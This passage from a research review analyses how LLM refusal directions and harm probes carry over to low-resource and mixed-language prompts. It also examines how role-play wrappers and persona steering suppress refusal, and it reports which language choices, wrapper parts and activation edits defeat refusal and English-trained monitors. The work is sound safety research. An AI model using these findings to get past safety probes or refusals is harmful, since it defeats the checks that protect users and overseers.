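A simple model shows how refusal can fall sharply while the direction stays the same. Suppose Llama refuses whenever a prompt's score along the direction exceeds a fixed threshold, and harmful prompts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every language. The compliance rates of 1.9% in English and 82.9% in Yoruba then imply that the average harmful prompt scores 2.1 standard deviations above the threshold in English and 0.95 below it in Yoruba. This drop of about three standard deviations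 accounts for the whole difference in compliance without any rotation of the direction. Ablating the direction still has an effect in Yoruba because it removes the remaining refusals.

The drop could come from a shift of all prompts, or from harmful prompts moving closer to harmless ones. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, and support it with silhouette scores, which measure how cleanly points fall into clusters. If a is a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and b is its average distance to the prompts in the other group, then its silhouette score is

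s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score for a language is the average over its prompts. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, next to the compliance rates.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% |
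| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% |

The clusters are less distinct outside English, but among the other languages the score doesn't match how often Llama refuses harmful requests. German has the lowest score in the table, yet Llama refuses almost every harmful request in German. Yoruba has the second-highest score, but Wang and colleagues note that its harmful prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless one.

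A silhouette score also can't detect a constant shift, because moving both groups by the same vector leaves every distance unchanged. And because the score uses distances in all dimensions, variation unrelated to harm lowers it. For two round clusters whose centres are four standard deviations apart, a probe along the line between them has an AUROC of 0.998, but the silhouette score is only about 0.25 if the prompts vary in ten dimensions, and about 0.07 if they vary in fifty. So the score of 0.218 in German is not evidence that a probe would fail there.

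The harmful prompts that the models answered provide better evidence. In plots of the activations, they lay between the refused harmful prompts and the harmless ones. The team computed a "jailbreak vector" by subtracting the average activation for refused harmful prompts from the average for answered ones. Subtracting this vector from the activations for answered prompts made the models refuse at least 75% of them in each of six languages. Adding it to the activations for refused prompts made Qwen and Gemma comply with 20% to 38% of them, depending on the language, and Llama with 21% to 100%.

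### A lower score, and sometimes more than that

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the text and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

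The team then extracted a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in all 23 languages along it. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than harmful prompts in other languages, but still higher than harmless prompts in the same language. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was above 0.85 in most languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but it had to be added more strongly in low-resource languages. These results are consistent with a downward shift in low-resource languages along a shared direction.

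A shift doesn't explain the results in every language, though. It should also make the model refuse fewer harmless prompts, but Qwen refused 39.8% of them in Yoruba, against 0.4% in English. It refused 43.5% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a prompt was harmful. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones.

In Amharic, too, detecting harm doesn't always lead to refusal. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the high-resource directions, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and added the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. In Qwen, it flagged 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts. But for 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts, Qwen didn't refuse even though the classifier had flagged the prompt and the intervention had added the direction.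 Strengthening the harm signal was not enough in these cases, so something between that signal and the reply must also work differently in Amharic. This almost never happened in Gemma, where most of the harmful prompts that the model still answered were ones the classifier had missed.

The refusal rates are rough estimates. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of WildGuard, and found that Gemma failed to refuse 33% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, compared with 57% in the earlier study. For Llama in Japanese, their figure was higher than the earlier one, at 43% compared with 25%. A model can also fail to refuse without giving an attacker anything useful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 non-harmful Chinese and Hindi answers from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals,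 and in another 51.5% the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

Machine translation adds another uncertainty. Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals, using a model that rates similarity of meaning. Dutch scored 91 out of 100 and Yoruba 72. Aziz and colleagues got about 92 for harmful Yoruba prompts with the same kind of measure, so the absolute numbers mean little. A high score also doesn't show that the translation reads naturally or that a native speaker would find it as harmful as the original.

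### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in the original PolyRefuse in which the models mostly failed to refuse, so the poor transfer from it might have been specific to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, again with WildGuard as the judge. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik.

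With baselines this high, raw compliance rates can mislead. A direction that does nothing at all will still leave the model complying with 92% of harmful prompts in Tajik. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of the remaining headroom that ablation closed:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c_before and c_after are the compliance rates before and after ablation. Δ = 1 means that ablation removed all remaining refusals, 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative value means that the model complied less often than before. For example, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, a gain of 0.098 out of a possible 0.121, so Δ = 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81.

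The table shows Δ for all 16 combinations, calculated from her compliance rates. Each row is the language that the direction came from.

| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction works in every language tested, which confirms the earlier result in two languages where the model almost never refuses. The Belarusian direction works well except on Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions fail even on their own languages. Ablating the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik at 92.0%. Ablating a refusal direction should increase compliance, but ablating the Bashkir direction reduced compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 72.2%.

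The Tajik direction closed 63% of the headroom in Belarusian and 30% in English, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. The values in the Tajik column are imprecise because the headroom there is only eight percentage points. Her 95% interval for compliance after ablating the Tajik direction in Tajik runs from 89.9% to 94.1%, so Δ could be between about −0.26 and 0.26, even if the baseline were exact.

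The procedure may contribute as much as the languages to these poor results, because it could pick a poor direction even if the model had a good one. It needs 128 harmful prompts that the model is likely to refuse, and PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. If the model refused these as rarely as it refuses the test prompts, only about 31 would qualify in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. The procedure then picks the candidate direction that best suppresses refusal in the source language, but in Tajik there is hardly any refusal to suppress.

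Bashkir and Tajik may have a refusal signal related to the English one, but at different layers. At layer 30, where the English and Belarusian directions came from, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. Similarity to the English direction peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. One model and three languages are too few to settle the question, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir.

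### Are the directions parallel everywhere?

In four African languages, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no alignment with English. They had native speakers correct machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The speakers also wrote a second version of each prompt adapted to local culture. For each language the team calculated how much of the English direction the difference-in-means vector retained:

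retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The retained share equals the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so rotation and shrinkage both reduce it. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, where the Swahili difference was about 62° from the English direction (cosine 0.46) and 59% as long. The literal and culturally adapted versions gave nearly the same directions, with cosines of at least 0.95.

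These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. Oppong and colleagues report a cosine of −0.02 for Swahili in Qwen, so the difference between harmful and safe Swahili prompts is almost perpendicular to the English direction. Both groups should then have nearly the same average score along that direction, and a probe using it would be close to guessing. Yet Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs well above chance in all their low-resource languages. The two papers used almost the same layer (15 and 16), so layer depth can't explain the discrepancy. Pooling ten languages may have given Aziz and colleagues a better direction than English alone. The choice of prompts probably matters more, because AdvBench commands differ from Alpaca instructions in obvious ways that survive translation.

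Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, also found large angles between languages. They translated 385 AdvBench prompts into 17 languages, along with harmless versions that replace only the harmful phrases. They trained separate probes for each language and compared the subspaces spanned by the probes' weights. The smallest angle between the English subspace and another language's averaged 40° to 65° for high-resource languages, depending on the model, and 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource group. Part of each angle is probably noise, because probe weights fitted to 770 prompts in several thousand dimensions vary a lot between samples.

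The same team found that one direction generalised better than these angles suggest. They fitted a five-dimensional refusal cone, starting from the English refusal direction, and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along each axis. Along the main axis, the average gap outside English was 55% of the English gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 62% in Aya Expanse 8B (a multilingual model) and 27% in Llama-3.1-8B. Along the other four axes, it was close to zero or negative. Some of the transfer comes from the fitting procedure, which favoured directions that also worked outside English. Even so, the main axis barely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the lowest-resource languages, such as Yoruba and Guaraní.

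### Reading an English probe in another language

A monitor depends on whether a probe trained in one language gives correct scores in another, and few studies test this directly. *Minionese* reports AUROCs of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource languages, but each probe had seen training examples in the language it was tested on. This shows that the information is present in those languages, but not whether an English probe can detect it. Oppong and colleagues applied English probes to their four languages, and the probes often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe. This could reflect either a constant shift in the scores or a loss of separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

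*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports the most informative test. Balani and Panda trained probes on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, then applied them without retraining to nine other languages. The easy condition tested whether the probes could distinguish AdvBench commands from Alpaca instructions. The hard condition tested whether they could distinguish the unsafe prompts in XSTest from its safe ones, which use similar wording. (The paper calls both sets safe, but the numbers of prompts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe ones.) The table gives the AUROC for English and five of the other languages.

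| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The English probe seems to work in every language on easy prompts, but on hard prompts it works well in French, fairly well in Hindi and poorly in the three low-resource languages. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.786 means even the best threshold would misclassify about 29% of the Swahili prompts in each group. In Amharic it would misclassify about 46%, which is little better than guessing. Resetting the threshold for each language, which a later section discusses, can't lower these error rates.

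The results cast doubt on the high AUROCs reported by Aziz and colleagues, who also took their harmful prompts mostly from AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca. The refusal direction may still separate the two sets after translation into Swahili largely because their topics differ. *False Sense of Security* found the same problem within English.

Bad translations could also explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda used a small translation model and checked its output with chrF, which scores the character overlap between the original and its back-translation. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but the AUROC in Qwen dropped by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. Balani and Panda take this as evidence that translation quality isn't the cause. But a single word can determine whether an XSTest prompt is safe, and an error in that word would hardly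 change chrF. The comparison between conditions is also partly confounded, because the harmful prompts and the layer (13 and 23 in Qwen) change along with the harmless prompts.

Low-resource languages also need more tokens per word, which might spread the relevant information more thinly. The number of tokens per English word correlated with the drop in AUROC, at 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. Hindi doesn't fit this explanation. In Qwen, it needs slightly more tokens than Amharic (5.3 against 5.2), but its AUROC dropped by 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

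Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts in five Indonesian language varieties that native speakers wrote or edited. With one harmful and one harmless example to set the threshold, the best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.902 in Gemma, 0.893 in Qwen and 0.713 in Llama. But the harmless prompts were machine translations from Alpaca, so the classifiers may have benefited from differences in style. Thresholds carried over from high-resource languages without any examples were often poorly calibrated, especially for Qwen and Llama.

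All of these probes read the end of the prompt, usually the response-start position, so their scores may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, which happens less often in low-resource languages. Comparable transfer tests at the request position are missing.

### Mixed-language prompts

Attackers can mix languages within one message, as multilingual speakers often do. Ifebi and colleagues kept each prompt in English except for the words that made it harmful, which they translated. With Yoruba words, 62% of the prompts got past Aya and 82% got past Llama; with Zulu words, 62% and 85% did. Writing a fully translated prompt in a different script was even more effective in some languages. Korean prompts in Latin letters succeeded 98% of the time against Aya and 99% against Llama. These results measure the models' behaviour. The team's probe experiments used plain translations, not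 mixed-language prompts or prompts in a different script.

In a small part of *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) interleaved English with ten other languages and scored the prompts with harmfulness probes from four families of chat models. This is the only direct probe test on mixed-language prompts among these studies. Probes trained only on English had an overall AUROC between 0.46 and 0.55 in each family, which is about chance. Training on all ten languages lowered the average by only 0.006, so a lack of multilingual training data doesn't seem to be the cause of the poor performance.

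It is still unclear whether mixing languages hides harm from an English probe, because the labels in this test came from Llama Guard rather than from the source of each prompt. If those labels partly reflect how the model responded, a probe for harmful requests could score near chance even if it worked as intended. Li and colleagues also didn't test full translations, so their result can't be compared with the drop that Balani and Panda found.

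## What does role-play change inside the model?

A role-play wrapper leaves the words of a request unchanged but gives the model a persona, places the request in a scenario and adds instructions for the answer. Models often comply with wrapped harmful requests that they would refuse without the wrapper. The wrapper might stop the model from recognising the harm, or it might stop the recognised harm from leading to a refusal. In the second case, a monitor that reads harm at the request position could still work. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested this in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, using four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B).

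### Matched requests in four wrappers

The team took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, a similar benchmark. For each request they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. Comparing these pairs is a stricter test than comparing AdvBench commands with everyday instructions, because most differences in topic and style should cancel out. Nobody outside the team checked the counterparts, and the team later found one that was still harmful and one that was malformed. The team placed both versions of each request in four wrappers, which present it as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study.

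Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaged over the four wrappers, they refused between 0% and 10.4%. The historical wrapper usually reduced refusals the least. Llama still refused 21% of the HarmBench requests with that wrapper, compared with 1.5% with the academic one.

The lower end of the first range is probably too low. It comes from Gemma, and the team counted Gemma's refusals by matching typical phrases. By that count, Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests. In a separate run on 257 of them, with language models as judges, it refused 98.8%. The phrase matching apparently missed many refusals, and it also determined which Gemma requests were included in the measurements below.

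### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Chowdhury and colleagues kept the pairs whose harmful version the model refused without a wrapper. They split these into requests that the model stopped refusing inside the wrapper (reversed refusals) and requests that it still refused (retained refusals). For each group, layer and position, they computed one difference in means for the plain prompts and one for the wrapped prompts:

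r = μ(harmful, plain) − μ(harmless, plain)

δ = μ(harmful, wrapped) − μ(harmless, wrapped)

The score is the part of the wrapped difference that lies along the plain one, as a share of the plain difference's length:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the original direction as they were without the wrapper, and 0 means they no longer differ along it. Oppong and colleagues used the same formula to compare languages. At the request position, averaged over all the request's tokens, the score is called harmfulness retention. At the response-start position, it is called refusal transfer. The difference at that position mixes harm with refusal, because the models refused the plain harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones.

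The table shows the AdvBench results. The scores are averages over the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, wrapped | Retention, reversed refusals | Transfer, reversed refusals | Transfer, retained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
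| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |

When role-play led a model to answer a request it had otherwise refused, most of the model's internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request, but little remained at the start of the response. More remained there when the model still refused. On HarmBench, three models had both reversed and retained refusals. Their retention, which measures the difference at the request, was 0.79 to 0.85 for reversed refusals. Their transfer, which measures it at the start of the response, was 0.17 to 0.25 for reversed refusals and 0.35 to 0.40 for retained ones.

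A low score can reflect shrinkage, rotation or both. In Llama on AdvBench, the difference at the request kept 99% of its length and turned by about 36°. At the start of the response, it kept 29% and turned by about 62°. At that same point, it kept 25% and turned by about 70° in Gemma, and kept 17% and turned by about 58° in Qwen2.5. Fitting a new probe to role-play prompts could correct for the rotation, but not for the shrinkage unless the spread within each group shrank too. Shrinkage also tracked refusal more closely than rotation did. The difference kept a smaller share of its length for reversed refusals than for retained ones in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that had both kinds, while the cosine was lower in only 13.

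For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short, generic system message that the wrapped prompts lacked. Gemma's chat template doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts didn't differ in this way, and its scores are close to the others'. In a later experiment that kept the system message constant, average refusal across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. So the missing message can't explain most of the change in behaviour, but it could have affected Llama's and Qwen's retention and transfer scores by an unknown amount.

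The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, although role-play was less effective there, with the security-exercise wrapper reducing refusal from 95.0% to 64.8%. Averaged over all layers, requests that went from refusal to a harmful answer had a retention of 0.74 and a transfer of 0.07. Transfer was 0.17 for requests the model still refused. In the three smaller models from the main comparison, automatically generated role-play prompts that succeeded had a retention of 0.88 to 0.94 and a transfer of 0.05 to 0.09. All of these prompts were in English, so the experiments didn't test role-play in languages where refusal is already weak.

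### How much of the drop concerns harm?

The order in which these models read text explains part of the contrast between the two positions. The wrappers put the task and the rules after the request, where they can't affect the request's activations. The request also contains the words that distinguish it from its harmless counterpart, so some difference will remain there however the model interprets them. The tokens at the response start are the same in every prompt, so any difference there has to come from earlier text, most of which is the wrapper. A long wrapper might dilute the difference between any two requests, whether or not that difference concerned harm.

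Dilution by the wrapper alone doesn't explain the gap between reversed and retained refusals, because both groups were inside the same wrappers. Transfer was higher for retained refusals in all 20 combinations. Some groups of retained refusals were tiny, however. Llama, for example, still refused only four of the AdvBench requests inside the academic wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a single reference direction taken from separate requests, and left out wrappers with few retained refusals. The gap persisted, at 0.22 to 0.45 depending on the model, benchmark and cut-off. But the requests that a model still refuses might be the most blatant ones, which would produce a stronger signal in any setting.

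Both scores compare averages and ignore the spread within each group, so they don't measure how well a probe would work. A probe could miss every wrapped request even with a retention of 0.8, because a constant shift cancels out of δ.

### Repairing and ablating the difference

To test whether the response-start activations influence refusal, the team edited them at one layer at a time. The "repair" test adds the missing part of the difference to the activations for wrapped harmful requests:

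h′ = h + α(r − δ)

With α = 1, this restores the average difference to its original value, since δ + (r − δ) = r. Most of the strongest results needed a larger α. In all four wrappers, editing Llama at layer 10 with α = 1.5 made it refuse every AdvBench request it had stopped refusing. The best settings for Qwen2.5 restored 71% to 100% of its lost refusals. In Qwen3, repair raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 in the military briefing, where the team tried only one value of α.

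The ablation test uses plain harmful requests and subtracts α times the activation's component along r. An α of 1 removes the component, as in the ablations of Arditi and colleagues, and an α of 2 reverses its sign. The best setting stopped 96.8% of refusals in Qwen2.5 on HarmBench. For Gemma, the best results ranged from 56% to 76%, and in Qwen3, ablation reduced refusal on AdvBench by at most 6.4 points. All of these best settings used an α of at least 2, so they reversed the component rather than only removing it.

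The peak numbers are also biased upward because the team tested each direction on the same requests they used to compute it. This overlap probably has a small effect, since a direction averaged over several hundred requests is unlikely to depend much on any one of them. Selection is a larger problem, because the team searched more than a hundred combinations of layer and strength in Llama and reported the best. Chowdhury and colleagues treat these searches as exploratory.

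The repair test shows that the response-start activations can control refusal during role-play, and the ablation test shows the same for plain requests. Neither test shows that the model complied because of weaker transfer. Because δ is small at this position, r − δ is mostly r, the ordinary difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Adding such a direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, so a successful repair might have overridden the effect of role-play without undoing it.

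### Persona, scenario and instructions

The wrappers have three parts: the persona, the scenario around the request, and the task and rules after it. To see which part matters, the team tested all eight combinations of these parts on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Answers not counted in the table were neither refusals nor harmful.

| Parts present | Refused | Harmful answer |
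|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Each part has a small effect by itself. The scenario adds 5.4 points to the rate of harmful answers and the instructions add 12.5. Together they raise the rate to 65.8%, compared with the 31.8% expected if their effects simply added up. The persona adds only 3.8 points to a plain request but 31.2 to a request that already has a scenario, so testing the persona alone would make it seem unimportant.

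The exact size of these interactions is uncertain. In the full data, which include Qwen3, the judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. If all the uncertain and ambiguous labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the extra effect of combining scenario and instructions could disappear. Adding the scenario to the instructions would still increase harmful answers by at least 10 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario would increase them by at least 18.

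Poetry seems to work similarly. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) removed individual poetic devices from harmful requests written as poems, and found that no single device was necessary or sufficient to get a harmful answer. Those answers resulted from an accumulation of unusual style and word choices.

### Side effects on harmless requests

The team also tried to cancel the effect of one part at a time. They averaged the activations at the start of the response with and without the scenario, then moved the activations for prompts with both a scenario and instructions towards the average without the scenario. This time they chose the settings on one set of requests and tested them on 258 others. The separation isn't perfect, because 230 of the 258 had appeared in earlier analyses of Llama. The table shows the results.

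| Model | Change in harmful answers, harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | 0.4% to 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | 1.2% to 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | 0.0% to 13.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | 0.0% to 0.3% |

In Gemma, the edit made the model refuse almost everything, so a direction that restores refusal can be a poor way to tell harmful from harmless role-play. The effect also depended on the other parts of the wrapper. With the persona present, the same kind of edit still reduced harmful answers by 68.1 points in Gemma, but by 14.1 in Llama and not at all in Qwen3.

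A narrower edit in Llama had fewer side effects. It replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layer 15 with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points on the security-exercise prompts and raised refusal of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. The edit was probably more selective than the broader one because each harmless request received outputs computed from its own text, whereas the broader edit added the same vector to every prompt. However, only 14.3% of Llama's answers to harmless requests were useful before the edit, and the judge marked 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so the small rise in refusals doesn't show that the edit preserved useful role-play.

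It isn't clear what these heads respond to, but it may be wording more than fiction itself. When the team took the heads' outputs from prompts that asked for instructions, which Llama refused, and inserted them into prompts that asked for an analysis, Llama gave fewer harmful answers. But swapping outputs between two wordings of the analysis prompt also changed the rate of harmful answers, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in the other.

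### Studies that find a weaker harm signal

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that many jailbreaks weaken the harm signal, including some based on personas or creative writing. They tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on four older chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the harm signal as the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and a harmfulness direction, which they computed from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered this cosine substantially. The largest drops tended to come from jailbreaks that hid the request among unrelated writing tasks, such as composing poems.

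The size of the drop didn't predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. In Qwen1.5-14B, a jailbreak that cast the model as an evil confidant caused a comparatively small drop but succeeded 97% of the time. The poem jailbreak succeeded only 30% of the time.

The choice of token explains part of the disagreement between Ball and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues. Ball and colleagues measured the signal at the tag that closes the user's message. Chowdhury and colleagues count that tag as part of the response start, where they too find a much weaker difference. When Ball and colleagues computed the direction from all the tokens of each question instead of the closing tag, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but it didn't disappear.

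The two studies also measured different things. Ball and colleagues compared harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, but did not test harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. A lower cosine could therefore mean that harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones, or that the jailbreak had shifted all prompts equally. The cosine also falls when a jailbreak adds a component at right angles to the direction, which would leave a linear probe's score unchanged. The retention and transfer scores detect a loss of separation but not a common shift. Either kind of change could cause a monitor with a fixed threshold to fail.

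Role-play changes a model's activations in partly the same way as other jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues computed the average change in activations that each type of jailbreak caused, and most pairs of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. They then took the vector for a jailbreak that uses a Machiavellian persona and subtracted it from the models' activations on a mixed set of successful jailbreaks. In every model, fewer than 5% of these jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length.

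Other evidence suggests that the harm signal survives role-play. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, the signal remained high at the end of the request under the DAN persona. Their fine-tuning, which ties refusal to the harm signal, also reduced the success rate of DeepInception, an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, from 24.5% to 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.7% to 1% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This is only weak support, because ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced the rate to 9% in both models. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, in which models in a role-play identified the safety risks in their written reasoning but complied anyway.

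These experiments measure average signals, not how often a fixed probe errs on role-play prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports such errors for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the prompt to get past the defences. A mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 attacked ones. The average score fell by 66.4 points, and the highest attacked score, −10.5, was below the blocking threshold of −5.2. Whether a lower threshold would have helped depends on how harmless prompts would score after the same changes.

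## How does persona affect refusal and the signals behind it?

A role-play wrapper changes the persona, the scenario and the instructions together. Steering can change the persona alone, without changing the prompt, by using a persona direction, which tracks the character the model is adopting or the kind of user it infers.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B two kinds of system prompt. One described an expert who answers every question in full, and the other told the model to withhold information, lecture the user or refuse. They used the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds, taken at the last token of the prompt, as a "compliant" direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT,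 a public benchmark. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

The table shows the results for Llama, including tests that combined the persona push with a second change. An answer counts as harmful if at least one of two automatic judges flagged it.

| Condition | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant persona | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
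| Persona, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |
| Persona, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Persona, then persona component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona, then persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona, then persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
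| Persona, then random component removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The simplest explanation would be that the compliant direction is the refusal direction reversed, so that adding one cancels the other. That would require a cosine near −1, but the cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The push in Llama was 3 units long, so at that angle it removed only about 0.54 units of refusal. Adding 2 units back at layer 22 should have more than made up for this, yet refusal recovered only to 42.8%. (The comparison is rough, because the paper scales its units separately at each layer.)

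The two directions may still be related, because the reversed compliant direction could be another of the perpendicular refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Half of the system prompts used to find the compliant direction explicitly told the model not to answer, so the direction may represent willingness to answer more than it represents a character.

Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona push, left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22, after the push, restored many refusals. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but that the persona stops the late layers from turning it into a refusal. A signal added at layer 14 would be blocked in the same way, while one added at layer 22 would bypass part of the block.

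The early test is weaker evidence than it looks, at least in Llama. Removing the persona component at layer 22 brought refusal back to 85.9%, but when Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at layer 14, the rate was only 31.9%, so the early addition itself evidently impairs refusal. The judges marked 95.8% of the answers in the early test as harmful, but those answers contained almost no usable information. A third judge, which scored leaked information from 0 to 3, gave them an average of 0.01.

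The most striking number in the table, the recovery to 96.8%, comes close to undoing the intervention by construction. Zhong and Li added the persona vector p at layer 20 and removed the component along it at the same layer. With p̂ for p scaled to length one and α for the strength, the algebra is

(h + αp) − ((h + αp) · p̂) p̂ = h − (h · p̂) p̂

The added vector drops out completely, so this test shows only that Llama still refuses after losing whatever persona component it already had at layer 20. Removal at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers have processed the added vector. It restored most refusals, while removing a random component there restored none. Removal at layer 24 restored only about half, probably because the model had already turned some of the added vector's effect into changes along other directions.

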